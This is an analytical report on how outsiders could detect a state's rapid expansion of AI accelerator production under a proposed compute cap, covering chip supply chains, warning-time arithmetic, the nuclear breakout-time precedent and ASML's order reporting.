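# Commercial Warning Signs of a Surge in AI Accelerator Production

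## How AI accelerators are made and what a production breakout would be

An AI accelerator is a chip package built for training and running AI models. It combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic dies and supply them with data. Training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators at once, and few companies can make them. Several groups have therefore proposed that states control AI through its hardware. States would agree on a compute cap, a limit on the AI computing power that parties may own, make or use, but no such cap is in force.

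Each party to a compute cap would want to know whether the others were complying. A state could violate the cap, or withdraw from it, by making far more AI accelerators. Chipmaking is a slow commercial business that involves machine orders, supply contracts, construction and hiring. The signs outsiders would see, and how early they would see them, depend largely on which stage of production the state would have to expand, because some stages need a new factory and others need only a change of schedule.

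### Caps and breakouts

A cap is usually set in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, that company's leading accelerator in 2024. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines it as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The treaty also expresses the unit as speed multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, which gives 989 × 16 = 15,824, so a chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score. The unit measures arithmetic but not memory. A newer accelerator can count as several H100e, so a factory can raise its output in H100e by switching to a better design without shipping more packages.

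The same draft limits all three things a cap can cover. Parties may keep clusters above 16 H100e (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) only in monitored facilities, and they may not run training above 10^24 operations. An executive council may also limit annual chip production so that nobody accumulates the spare capacity for a "rapid breakout". Other proposals set much higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, including one with a ceiling of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100e.

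Two of those eight proposals would cap production, and six would track chips as factories make them. A later plan, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, calls for joint American and Chinese control of new chip supply, with auditors in the factories, according to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

A production breakout is a rapid rise in accelerator output by a party that intends to exceed a compute cap. In a stockpile breakout, the party exceeds the cap with existing accelerators that it hid or held back. The party can use stockpiled chips once it decides to and has power and cooling for them, whereas new chips must first be produced through the industry's whole supply chain.

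The two overlap more than their definitions suggest. In the *Methodology* for its data on chip components, the research group Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held roughly 700,000 H200 accelerators in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers once export approval was granted. A party that built up a similar stock of finished chips before leaving an agreement would be doing some of both.

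### From wafer to server

Production starts with a design. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. A party that wants more of a chip it already makes can skip this step, and presumably would if it were in a hurry.

The design goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, usually 300 millimetres across. The fab lays down a thin film of material, coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, and shines ultraviolet light through a photomask, which works like a stencil. It then develops the pattern and etches away the film where the coating is gone. It repeats this layer by layer, over hundreds of steps, first for the transistors and then for the metal wiring that connects them. Printing the pattern, called lithography, requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the most advanced chips, and the Dutch company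 ASML makes all the EUV machines.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates this stage, with about 90% of the world's advanced wafer capacity (range 85% to 95%), Epoch AI estimates. Most AI chips are made with the family of processes that TSMC labels 5-nanometre, and Scher and colleagues think that only two or three plants run it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), using a broader count, puts the number of fabs for all AI chip production at fewer than 20.

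HBM comes from different factories. It begins as ordinary memory (DRAM) wafers. According to Hsu (2025), the maker then etches vertical holes through the silicon, fills them with copper, adds wiring and solder bumps, grinds the wafer thin, stacks the chips and moulds the stack in resin. A finished stack has eight or twelve memory layers on a base die. Three companies make HBM, namely SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. Tom's Hardware reports that all of their production is in South Korea, Taiwan and Japan, and TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, expected SK hynix to keep the dominant share this year. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of spending on AI chip components at the end of 2025, against 13–14% for the logic dies.

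Advanced packaging connects the logic dies to the memory. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a base that carries the dense wiring between them. The assembly is then mounted on a substrate, the layered board that connects the package to the server's circuit board. Substrate production is concentrated in Japan and Taiwan. The packaged chips go through final tests, including a "burn-in" at extreme temperatures and voltages. Server makers then mount the accelerators on boards, build the boards into servers and install the servers in data-centre racks. Installation is quick if a hall with power and cooling is ready, but very slow if one still has to be built.

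| Step | Approximate time | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logic wafer, start to finish | 3–4 months | Industry rule of thumb: a day or more per patterned layer |
| HBM, wafer start to final packaging | More than 6 months | TrendForce figure from the 2024 market |
| Testing and cutting the logic wafer | 1–4 weeks | Epoch AI |
| CoWoS packaging, final assembly and test | About 8 weeks (6–10) | Epoch AI |

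These numbers are less certain than they look in the table. The HBM figure was reported by the trade site TweakTown more than two years ago. Epoch AI's figures are assumptions chosen to match component use with later sales, not measured production times. Still, they are good enough for a rough estimate. Logic and memory are made in parallel, and packaging cannot begin until both are ready. The logic side takes about half a year from blank wafer to shipped accelerator. The memory side takes up to eight months, if the six-month figure excludes the time in CoWoS. So a party that already owned every machine it needed would still wait six to eight months for the first accelerator made entirely from new wafers.

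A company that already has memory and tested dies in stock can finish accelerators sooner, because only packaging remains, which takes about eight weeks. In January 2026 Nvidia had $8.8 billion of half-finished goods and $3.8 billion of raw materials on its books. Epoch AI assumes that the data-centre share of the raw materials was mostly HBM.

China is building its own supply chain, in addition to the one described so far, which runs through Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Huawei designs the Ascend accelerators, and the foundry SMIC makes their logic dies. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines because export controls keep EUV out of China. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says Huawei has run tens of thousands of wafers on SMIC's 7-nanometre-class lines. In a separate analysis, the firm expected HBM to become the bottleneck on Huawei's output.

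Because there are two supply chains, outsiders could see more of an American surge than of a Chinese one that used Chinese fabs, memory and packaging. An American surge would at present depend on foreign firms. The dies that TSMC makes in Arizona for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators still go to Taiwan for packaging, and no factory in the United States makes HBM, so the surge would show up in the order books of Taiwanese and Korean companies. The Chinese surge would leave far fewer records abroad, and even the factory buildings can mislead observers. SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC fabs that work as one factory because a bridge carries wafers between them on an overhead track, although American export rules treat them as two and restrict only one. The argument that monitoring is feasible because the supply chain is concentrated is therefore right about TSMC and its suppliers but weaker for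 China.

### Four routes to higher output

A party that wanted many more accelerators could build new fabs, add packaging and memory capacity, shift wafer capacity from other chips, or restart idle lines. It would probably combine these approaches, because some stages of production are shorter of capacity than others. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic.

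**New fabs.** Building a new fab is the slowest route. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up. Developing a new process as well stretches the total to five to seven years, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC had completed construction of its second Arizona fab by April 2026, but volume production there will start in the third quarter of 2027, at least fifteen months later. TSMC had already brought that date forward, according to a report on its October call in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). The signs of a new fab are a large building site, orders for lithography and other machines, and heavy hiring, all of which appear years before the chips.

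**More packaging and memory.** Packaging capacity can grow much faster than fab capacity. Analysts' figures collected by Epoch AI put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 two years later, a nearly fivefold increase in about the time TSMC needs to build one fab. Memory output is harder to expand quickly. A DRAM maker can convert ordinary lines to HBM, but SemiAnalysis identifies the tools for the vertical copper connections as the main bottleneck. New HBM products also take time to reach stable yields, meaning a steady share of working stacks. TrendForce (2024) found that earlier generations needed at least two quarters. The signs of this route are orders for bonding and etching tools, long-term contracts for HBM and substrates, and some construction, though less than a new fab would need.

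**Moving existing wafer capacity.** Phones, PCs and ordinary servers use the same advanced processes as accelerators. If AI chips took 12% of advanced logic wafers in 2025, giving them all of those wafers would have multiplied their supply of logic by at most roughly eight without new fabs. That maximum has probably fallen since. High-performance computing, a category that includes accelerators and other processors, made up 66% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 22% for smartphones. But switching capacity is routine. TSMC is converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre work and shares capacity among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines to relieve shortages.

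On its own, though, the switch would add few finished accelerators, because the extra dies would also need packaging and HBM, and accelerators already use almost all of the supply of both. Intel could eventually relieve some of the pressure on packaging, but not on HBM. Tom's Hardware reports that Google has booked Intel to package more than three million of its accelerators in 2028. Reallocation would therefore show up indirectly, through a shortage of phone and PC chips, orders for new photomasks, and a jump in demand for HBM, packaging and substrates.

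**Restarting idle lines.** Hardly any advanced lines are idle today, because TSMC cannot meet its customers' demand. A compute cap agreement that held production well below current levels would leave fabs, packaging lines and memory lines idle, with their machines still installed and their engineers looking for other work. Restarting them would require no building permit or order to ASML, so the remaining warning signs would be rising electricity use, deliveries of chemicals and gases, and returning staff.

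*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes using satellite imagery and electricity monitoring to verify that fabs have shut down. The same methods should also work well for detecting a restart at a fab that has shut down completely. They would work much less well at a fab running at half speed to make permitted chips, because its cleanrooms are already drawing power.

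Restarting idle lines is the most worrying of the four routes because it needs no new buildings or machines and so leaves the fewest traces. A cap would create this opportunity by leaving lines idle. How much of this capacity survives depends on what the agreement does with surplus equipment. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world decommissioned both its AI chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose a more permissive design, partly to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and acknowledge the concern that it leaves a shorter breakout time.

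### Open and covert surges

A party could do any of this openly by withdrawing from the agreement, or announcing that it no longer felt bound, and then placing its orders at full speed. Outsiders would easily see this, but they might not have time to respond before the chips were running. Scher and colleagues say their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones, for which they fall back on export controls, sanctions and, ultimately, disruption. Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about the supply side. They argue that the world has only a handful of fabs, packaging plants and HBM producers and could halt production at any of them. That works if the plants belong to someone who agrees to halt, but a state breaking out with factories on its own soil would not agree.

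In a covert surge, a party would raise production while claiming to comply with the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret fab for frontier AI chips infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex, so the cheating would have to happen inside known plants. A fab could record accelerator wafers as phone chips, or understate the share of dies that work. This could be hard to detect because it would take few wafers. Epoch AI's estimates imply that TSMC shipped about 976,000 wafers on its 3- and 5-nanometre processes in the last quarter of 2025. A thousand wafers, about 0.1% of that total, would supply logic for ten thousand accelerators or more, at dozens of usable dies per wafer. Those accelerators would still need HBM and advanced packaging, where AI chips are most of the business and a diversion would be much harder to hide in the totals.

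Scher and colleagues single out a mixed case as especially concerning, in which a country joins the agreement, builds up an AI chip supply chain as a member, and then withdraws. Every fab and machine order would be visible for years beforehand, but all of it could be legal until the day of withdrawal.

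## What warning time means and how to calculate it

If a party orders a machine three years before the first chip, outsiders get three years' notice only if they see the order that day and understand it at once. In practice they lose time twice. The order becomes visible some while after the party places it, and an observer then needs more time to notice it and work out what it means. The warning time, W, is what remains:

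W = L − s − d

Warning time is W = L − s − d. The lead time, L, runs from the commitment (an order, a ground-breaking, a decision to restart a line) until the first extra accelerators are running. The time from the commitment to the first trace an outsider could observe is s. The detection lag, d, runs from that trace until an observer has noticed and understood it. W is negative when observers find out after the chips are running.

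Other states also need time to decide on a response and carry it out. Warning is useful only if W is greater than this response time, R.

Since s and d cannot be negative, W can never exceed L. This matters most for idle production lines, where L could be as short as the six to eight months it takes to turn new wafers into accelerators. If the other parties need nine months to respond, even perfect monitoring would not give them enough warning. They would have to lengthen L, for instance by having the idle machines removed, or learn to respond faster.

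### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A party orders packaging and memory equipment, and its first extra accelerators are running 20 months later. The orders appear in the equipment maker's quarterly report after three months, and an analyst recognises what they mean two months after that. The warning time, W, is therefore 20 − 3 − 2 = 15 months. If the other parties need nine months to respond (R), they have six months to spare.

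| Case | L | s | d | W | W − R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt disclosure, quick analyst | 20 | 3 | 2 | 15 | +6 |
| Slow analyst | 20 | 3 | 9 | 8 | −1 |
| Late disclosure | 20 | 11 | 2 | 7 | −2 |
| Late disclosure and slow analyst | 20 | 11 | 9 | 0 | −9 |

The slow analyst reads the report on time but mistakes the orders for ordinary growth for nine months. In the late-disclosure case, the maker leaves the orders out of its quarterly reports and first reveals them in an annual report. Either delay alone brings W below R, and together they use up all 20 months.

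A month of delay reduces warning time equally whether it comes from late disclosure or slow analysis, but the remedies differ. Disclosure rules can shorten the disclosure lag, s. The detection lag depends on how many people are looking and how sure they want to be before raising an alarm. An analyst who waits for more evidence will raise fewer false alarms but leave less time to act on the true ones.

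When a surge leaves several traces, the trace with the smallest s + d sets the warning time, even if another trace appears earlier. Suppose a building site is visible after one month but looks like any other chip plant for another year. A memory contract is discovered after five months, and an analyst understands what it means within another month. Analysts would recognize the surge from the site in month 13 and from the contract in month 6.

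### The first chip and the quantity that matters

A surge in accelerator production becomes a threat once a party has accumulated enough computing power for a prohibited training run. This may take many months of extra output, and those months add to the warning time.

How many months depends on the cap. The number of H100e needed for a run is

N = C / (u × F × T)

where C is the number of operations in the run, F is the speed of one H100e (989 trillion operations per second), T is the length of the run and u is the fraction of the rated speed that the chips achieve in practice. With u at 40% and a run of 90 days, one H100e performs about 3 × 10^21 operations. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four state a limit above which training is prohibited, and these limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The table applies them to the invented example, with extra output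 of 25,000 H100e a month.

| Training limit (operations) | H100e needed | Time to produce them | Warning, prompt case | Warning, worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | about 325 | less than a day | 15 months | 0 |
| 10^25 | about 3,250 | 4 days | 15 months | 0 |
| 10^27 | about 325,000 | 13 months | 28 months | 13 months |

Under the strictest limit, production reaches the quantity that matters on practically the same day the first chip starts running. Under the loosest, it takes another 13 months, so even observers who learned of the surge when the first chip started running would have time to respond. A loose limit is easier to protect in this sense, but only because it allows so much.

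The 13-month figure is probably an overestimate, because a party to the agreement could divert accelerators it already has in permitted use. If it diverted 200,000 H100e, it would need only 125,000 more, or five months of extra output.

The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability also falls over time, by about threefold each year according to a historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite. If that trend continued from the day of the commitment, the party would need less than two months after its first extra accelerators started, instead of 13, to match what a run of 10^27 operations would have achieved on that day. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on algorithms as well as chips. They also point out that progress can come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power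 needed by a factor of about seven on its own. Another jump of that size would bring the second end point much closer without showing up in anyone's orders.

The training run adds 90 days in this example, but a response has to take effect before the run ends. In *Proving the Negative*, an article on arms control and AI, Daley (2026) argues that a regime that detects a prohibited run only after the model has been trained and copied provides information but no warning.

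### The nuclear precedent

Diplomats already use a similar measure for nuclear weapons called breakout time, which is the time a state would need to produce enough nuclear material for one bomb. *Timing Bombs and the Temporal Dynamics of Iranian Nuclear Security* traces the measure to the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020), Iran's breakout time was two to three months before an interim agreement in 2013 and about 12 months under the 2015 deal. Supporters of the deal valued those 12 months as time for other countries to respond. JINSA (2022), an American advocacy group that focuses on security and Israel, warned that with a breakout time of less than two months, the United States and its partners might struggle to detect a dash for a bomb and respond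 effectively.

Breakout time in this sense corresponds to L, measured until the state has produced the quantity that matters, rather than to W. A breakout time of 12 months gives 12 months of warning only if inspectors notice on the first day. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* separates three questions: how quickly a state could produce the material, whether anyone would detect the effort before it finished, and whether anyone could stop it.

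Nuclear analysts also disagree about the end point. The Arms Control Association notes that a state with enough material still has to build the weapon, which former American officials thought would take Iran about a year. It adds that a single untested bomb would have limited value. Monitors still concentrate on the material. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that a state can assemble a weapon in small laboratories, whereas enrichment and reprocessing need large plants or give off detectable emissions. The case for watching chip production is much the same.

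The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has quantified all of this. Its "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of material with which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. Its conversion times are estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming it has already built and tested everything else. The agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) also includes timeliness goals, which are targets for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion.

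| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium, or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

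A state that diverted plutonium metal could finish converting it into parts about three weeks before the inspectors' deadline for detecting the diversion, so W could be negative even if the inspectors met that deadline.

American law sets a stricter standard than the IAEA's. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, officials deciding whether another country may extract plutonium from American-supplied fuel must give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would get timely warning of a diversion, "well in advance" of the time when that country could make a bomb. In *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard*, Greenberg (2019) contrasts this with the IAEA's aim of "timely detection", which means detection within the conversion time. In the terms used here, timely detection requires W to be greater than zero, and timely warning requires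 W to be greater than R.

The stricter standard did not last in practice. According to Greenberg, successive administrations, starting with Reagan's, replaced case-by-case decisions with approvals lasting about 30 years, although nobody could know how timely a warning would be three decades later. A similar judgement about AI chips would go out of date much faster because the computing power needed is falling so quickly.

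### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

The analogy between nuclear weapons and frontier AI is strongest on the physical side. Both depend on an input that few organisations can make, and outsiders can see its production more easily than its final use. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adds that nuclear and AI agreements both have to cover companies as well as governments and keep track of goods with peaceful uses. Baker finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failure, but that an earlier system designed around declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

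Commercial volume is the biggest difference. The IAEA accounts for material in kilograms, while TSMC ships nearly a million advanced wafers a quarter to customers who have lawful reasons to want more every year. A jump in chip orders usually has an innocent explanation, and analysts will take longer to rule it out than they would for a diversion of plutonium, which has few innocent explanations, so d is likely to be larger for chips.

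Nobody has agreed on a significant quantity of computing power either, and the proposed training limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Negotiators could choose a number, but the nuclear experience suggests that they would bargain over the cost of inspections as well as the danger. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, stresses that the IAEA's figure is not the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium, while the IAEA uses 8 kg. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, on a budget that is already too small.

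Finally, a hoard of chips loses value against rivals who keep buying, because accelerators wear out and newer ones outperform them. Eight kilograms of plutonium, by contrast, will still be a significant quantity in 30 years. Better algorithms make a hoard more valuable, since the same chips can train more capable models each year. If a cap has stopped rivals from buying, the hoard mostly gains value.

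Breakout time measures a state's capability but not its intent, and the same weakness applies to chips. Iran's breakout time had fallen to between three and six months by June 2020, yet the US State Department judged that Iran had not decided to build a bomb. Likewise, a country with large, lawful chip factories has a short L whether or not it plans to cheat.

### What has to fit into the response time

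Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection alone would not deter a violator, who must also expect to lose more than it gains. R is the time needed to impose that loss. It starts when one observer understands what is happening, and it covers confirming the finding, consulting allies, inspecting the suspect plants, and then imposing sanctions or building up in return. The nine months in the invented example might be two for confirmation, two for consultation, one for inspection and four before sanctions hurt.

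Confirmation could take much longer than two months, because the observer has to convince other governments. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, recalls that in the 1980s many American allies did not believe US claims that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Commercial traces should be easier to share than secret intelligence, since an ally can read the same company reports. But Roberts also suspects that some governments find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in punishing anyone, and making the evidence public would not change that.

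Parties can shorten R by agreeing on the consequences in advance. Daley suggests a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, followed by graduated steps such as closer inspection or the loss of market access. Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify a response. According to Roberts, Iklé was sceptical about sanctions because he expected them to be hard to sustain and to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones.

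A matching build-up follows a different arithmetic. Suppose the responding state has the same industry as the violator and therefore the same lead time, and that it needs c months to decide. It starts building at s + d + c and has its first extra accelerators L months after that. The violator had its own at L, so the responder is behind by

s + d + c

and L has dropped out. A long lead time does nothing for a state whose only answer is to build the same thing. With c at three months, the responder in the worked example would be eight months behind in the prompt case and 23 months behind in the worst one. It could do better only if it had idle lines or spare chips, which would leave it with a short breakout time of its own.

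Iklé thought that measures which only restored the balance would be a weak deterrent. He summarized the cheat's position as "heads you lose, tails we're even", meaning that the cheat wins if nobody notices and is no worse off if somebody does.

### Warning as a bargain of its own

Daley considers a world in which the United States and China keep competing but agree to warn each other. In the test case, each side declares in advance any training run above a set size and lets the other monitor it. Daley calls this a weaker bargain than a cap. It should be easier to reach, since neither side has to stop developing AI. Each side gets a smaller s + d, and so a smaller gap to make up if the other surges.

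The bargain makes sense only if both sides expect development to continue, neither believes that a small lead will become a lasting monopoly, and an emergency counter-mobilisation would cost more than either could gain by concealment. If a large enough lead were decisive, the country in front would have no reason to give warning. Many people in AI think such a lead might be decisive, so the second condition may well fail.

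Daley's main reason for caution is that monitoring exposes secrets. To check that a run stayed below a threshold, inspectors may need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The same facts reveal how fast a country could mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. A government that fears this will restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which increase the government's fear of exposure. Better analysis tools do not break the cycle, because they also extract more secrets from the same data.

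Something similar happened in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from seismologists. The treaty the two sides signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspections.

Baker is more hopeful. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker expects AI companies' fears about secrecy to be manageable too, provided engineers first develop ways to inspect chips without exposing what runs on them.

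Commercial traces avoid part of the problem, because outsiders can read an equipment maker's accounts or photograph a building site without entering a facility. But Daley includes hiring and supply-chain movements among the data a rival could combine to estimate how fast a country can mobilise. A government worried about that could tell its companies to publish less, which would increase s.

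## Orders for lithography and other chipmaking machines

ASML reported every quarter how much its customers had ordered until the end of 2025, when it stopped without any government asking it to. This removed an early sign of a production surge, because a chipmaker usually has to order lithography machines a year or more before a new line can make anything.

### From order to first chips

ASML builds a machine after the chipmaker signs a contract and pays a deposit. In Insider Monkey's *ASML Holding N.V. (NASDAQ:ASML) Q1 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*, a UBS analyst recalls that ASML had given a lead time of 12 months or more for EUV machines. Sterling, a Reuters journalist, puts the lead time for new ASML orders in general at about six to 18 months. DUV machines are simpler and ASML has made them for much longer, so their lead times are probably nearer the short end of that range.

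ASML normally tests a machine at its own plant, takes it apart for shipping and tests it again in the customer's fab. When customers are in a hurry, it can skip some of the factory tests. AllMind's *ASML Q1 2022 Earnings Call* records that these "fast shipments" pushed some revenue from 2022 into 2023, although the customers already had the machines. An observer who relied on sales figures would therefore learn of a rushed delivery later than of an ordinary one, whereas a warning system should detect rushed deliveries sooner.

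Once the machine is installed, engineers qualify it by showing that it prints accurately and reliably enough for production. How long this takes depends on how new the machine is. ASML's newest EUV generation, called High-NA, prints finer features than the standard one. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that proving such a platform typically takes 12 to 18 months from the shipment of production machines (van Gerven, 2025, *Shipment of ASML’s high-NA tools to start “within a few months”*). The Belgian research institute imec hopes to be quicker, and aims to qualify the High-NA machine it received in 2026 in the fourth quarter of that year (Tom's Hardware, *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*). A party in a hurry would avoid new models and buy more copies of a machine that its engineers already run, since qualifying those should take a few months at most.

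The last step is to run wafers through the whole line. Turning a wafer into finished chips can take up to six months, according to ASML's *Strategic report*.

| Step | EUV | DUV | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order to shipment, without a long queue | 12 months or more | 6–18 months | Insider Monkey for EUV; Sterling's range for all ASML orders |
| Installation and qualification of a familiar model | 3–6 months | 2–4 months | Rough estimate |
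| Wafer to finished chip | Up to 6 months | Up to 6 months | ASML |
| Total | About two years | About 14–28 months | Sum of the rows |

The installation time is the least certain estimate in the table. Even if it were wrong by a factor of two, the EUV total would still be between one and a half and two and a half years, because building the machine takes most of that time. The totals also assume that a cleanroom is ready when the machine arrives.

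### The end of quarterly bookings

ASML (2026) reported bookings of €13.2 billion for the fourth quarter of 2025, the largest of any quarter that year, including €7.4 billion for EUV. Bookings in the previous quarter were €5.4 billion, including €3.6 billion for EUV (ASML, 2025). The backlog, which is the value of accepted orders that ASML has not yet recorded as sales, was €38.8 billion at the end of the year, or about 19 months of work at the 2025 rate of machine sales. ASML counts an order only when it accepts a written authorisation, so these figures exclude talks and informal reservations.

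ASML announced in January 2025 that it would stop publishing quarterly bookings from 2026, and it now reports its backlog once a year. Sterling reported that the company considered the quarterly figure too "lumpy" and blamed it for sharp swings in the share price. Bookings were indeed uneven, rising from €2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to €7.1 billion in the fourth, probably because of when TSMC placed its orders. ASML argued that its forecasts were a better guide because it bases them on talks with chipmakers about their plans.

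Analysts were only mildly unhappy. Sara Russo of Bernstein regretted losing a way to track average bookings and judge how secure the next 12 months or more of business were, but agreed that a single quarter's bookings meant little. Michael Roeg of Degroof Petercam at first thought the change reduced transparency, but then decided that the investment budgets of TSMC, Intel and Samsung were informative enough.

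A sudden large order is mostly noise to investors trying to predict revenue, but treaty monitors would want to see it because it might indicate a breakout. They would therefore want ASML to keep reporting the order figure for much the same reason that the company dropped it.

ASML's switch from quarterly to yearly order reporting adds roughly five months to s, the time before outsiders can see a trace, for anyone who relies on its published order figures. ASML publishes results two to four weeks after a quarter ends. If an order is equally likely to fall on any day of the year, it appeared in quarterly reports after about two months on average. With yearly reports, the average delay is about seven months, and an order signed in early January takes almost 13 months to appear.

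Outsiders can still estimate a year's bookings by adding the change in the backlog to the value of machines sold. For 2025 this gives 38.8 − 35.9 + 24.5 = €27.4 billion, close to the €28.0 billion that ASML reported. But the method works only once a year, and it does not separate EUV from DUV or show whether the orders came in one burst. An analyst would probably need longer to recognise a surge from such limited data, which lengthens the detection lag, d, as well.

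Results published since then confirm the loss. Heise's *Lithography systems* noted that the figures for the first quarter of 2026 covered only past sales. After the October results, JPMorgan specialists found the report "somewhat light on information", according to MarketWatch's *Chip bellwether ASML says customers are already asking to place orders* (2026). ASML presumably still counts its orders, so a compute cap agreement could require it to report them confidentially to an inspectorate every month. That would cut s to a few weeks without bringing back the share price swings.

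### What a full order book does to lead time

By October 2026 ASML could not meet demand. It expected to make 65 EUV machines in 2026 and planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and again in 2028, to about 110 a year. Fouquet said this would still fall short of demand in both years. ASML was considering making perhaps a dozen more machines a year, according to KSL's *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*, a Reuters analysis. The first phase of its new plant in Eindhoven will not open until 2029.

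Customers were already asking to place orders for 2029 and sometimes 2030. ASML was not accepting those orders yet because its finance chief, Roger Dassen, did not want to fill the order book with early requests and then turn away later customers. ASML demanded down payments on the orders it did accept, which Dassen called "enough to hurt" if the customer cancelled.

Niederste-Berg's German trade press article *Neue Bestellungen erst ab 2029* reported that EUV capacity was sold out through 2028, a stronger claim than Reuters made. Fouquet had just described "a lot of order intake for 2028", so a few 2028 delivery slots may still have been open that month. Even so, a company that ordered its first EUV machine in December 2026 would probably wait until 2029, at least 25 months. Installation, qualification and the first wafers would add nine to twelve months, for a total lead time of about three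 years.

An established customer faces no such wait. TSMC said in July that it did not expect equipment supply to limit its expansion, which suggests that it had already secured the machines it needed. If a government decided to break out when its chipmaker already had scanners due in three months, all ordered for lawful purposes, the chipmaker would place no new orders. The scanners would arrive on schedule, and the first extra chips would follow 12 to 15 months after the decision. The delivery would not look suspicious because it was already expected.

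When toolmakers' order books are full, a party without machines on order has to wait longer for them, while one that already has orders can expand production without placing new ones that monitors might notice. Monitors would therefore need to know who holds the delivery slots as well as who is placing new orders.

The queue might disappear under a compute cap. The AI boom created it, and a cap that held down accelerator production would remove much of that demand. Customers would postpone or cancel deliveries, even if they had made down payments. ASML would then have spare capacity, and perhaps finished machines without a buyer, which it could ship within weeks. An estimate of warning time under a cap should therefore start from the ordinary lead time of 12 months, or something shorter, rather than the three-year wait of 2026.

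### How much one machine can print

A breakout might not need many machines. ASML's current standard EUV scanner prints 220 wafers an hour. Suppose it does useful work half the time, and each wafer of accelerator dies has to pass through it 20 times. In a year it could handle

220 × 8,760 × 0.5 / 20 ≈ 48,000 wafers

At a cautious ten accelerators per wafer, that is enough logic for 480,000 accelerators. Reaching even the loosest training limit discussed earlier, 10^27 operations, takes only about 325,000 H100e. One scanner, priced at about $200 million, could print the logic for that many in roughly eight months.

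The party would still need HBM, packaging and the rest of the production line. But one or two extra scanners would be impossible to pick out from ASML's totals, since the company plans to make about 85 in 2027. Their output would be just as hard to detect in the world's wafer capacity. ASML expects chipmakers to add an average of 780,000 wafers a month of capacity every year until 2030, and the scanner in this example would account for about 4,000 of them.

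Chipmakers can add some capacity without buying new machines. ASML sells upgrades that make scanners already in use faster, and one of its responses to the shortage in October 2026 was to upgrade more of them. Its definition of bookings covers orders for whole systems, so bookings would not have included upgrades even before 2026. The company reports upgrades each quarter in a separate line, which grew by 26% in 2025 to €8.2 billion, but that line also includes maintenance such as routine repairs.

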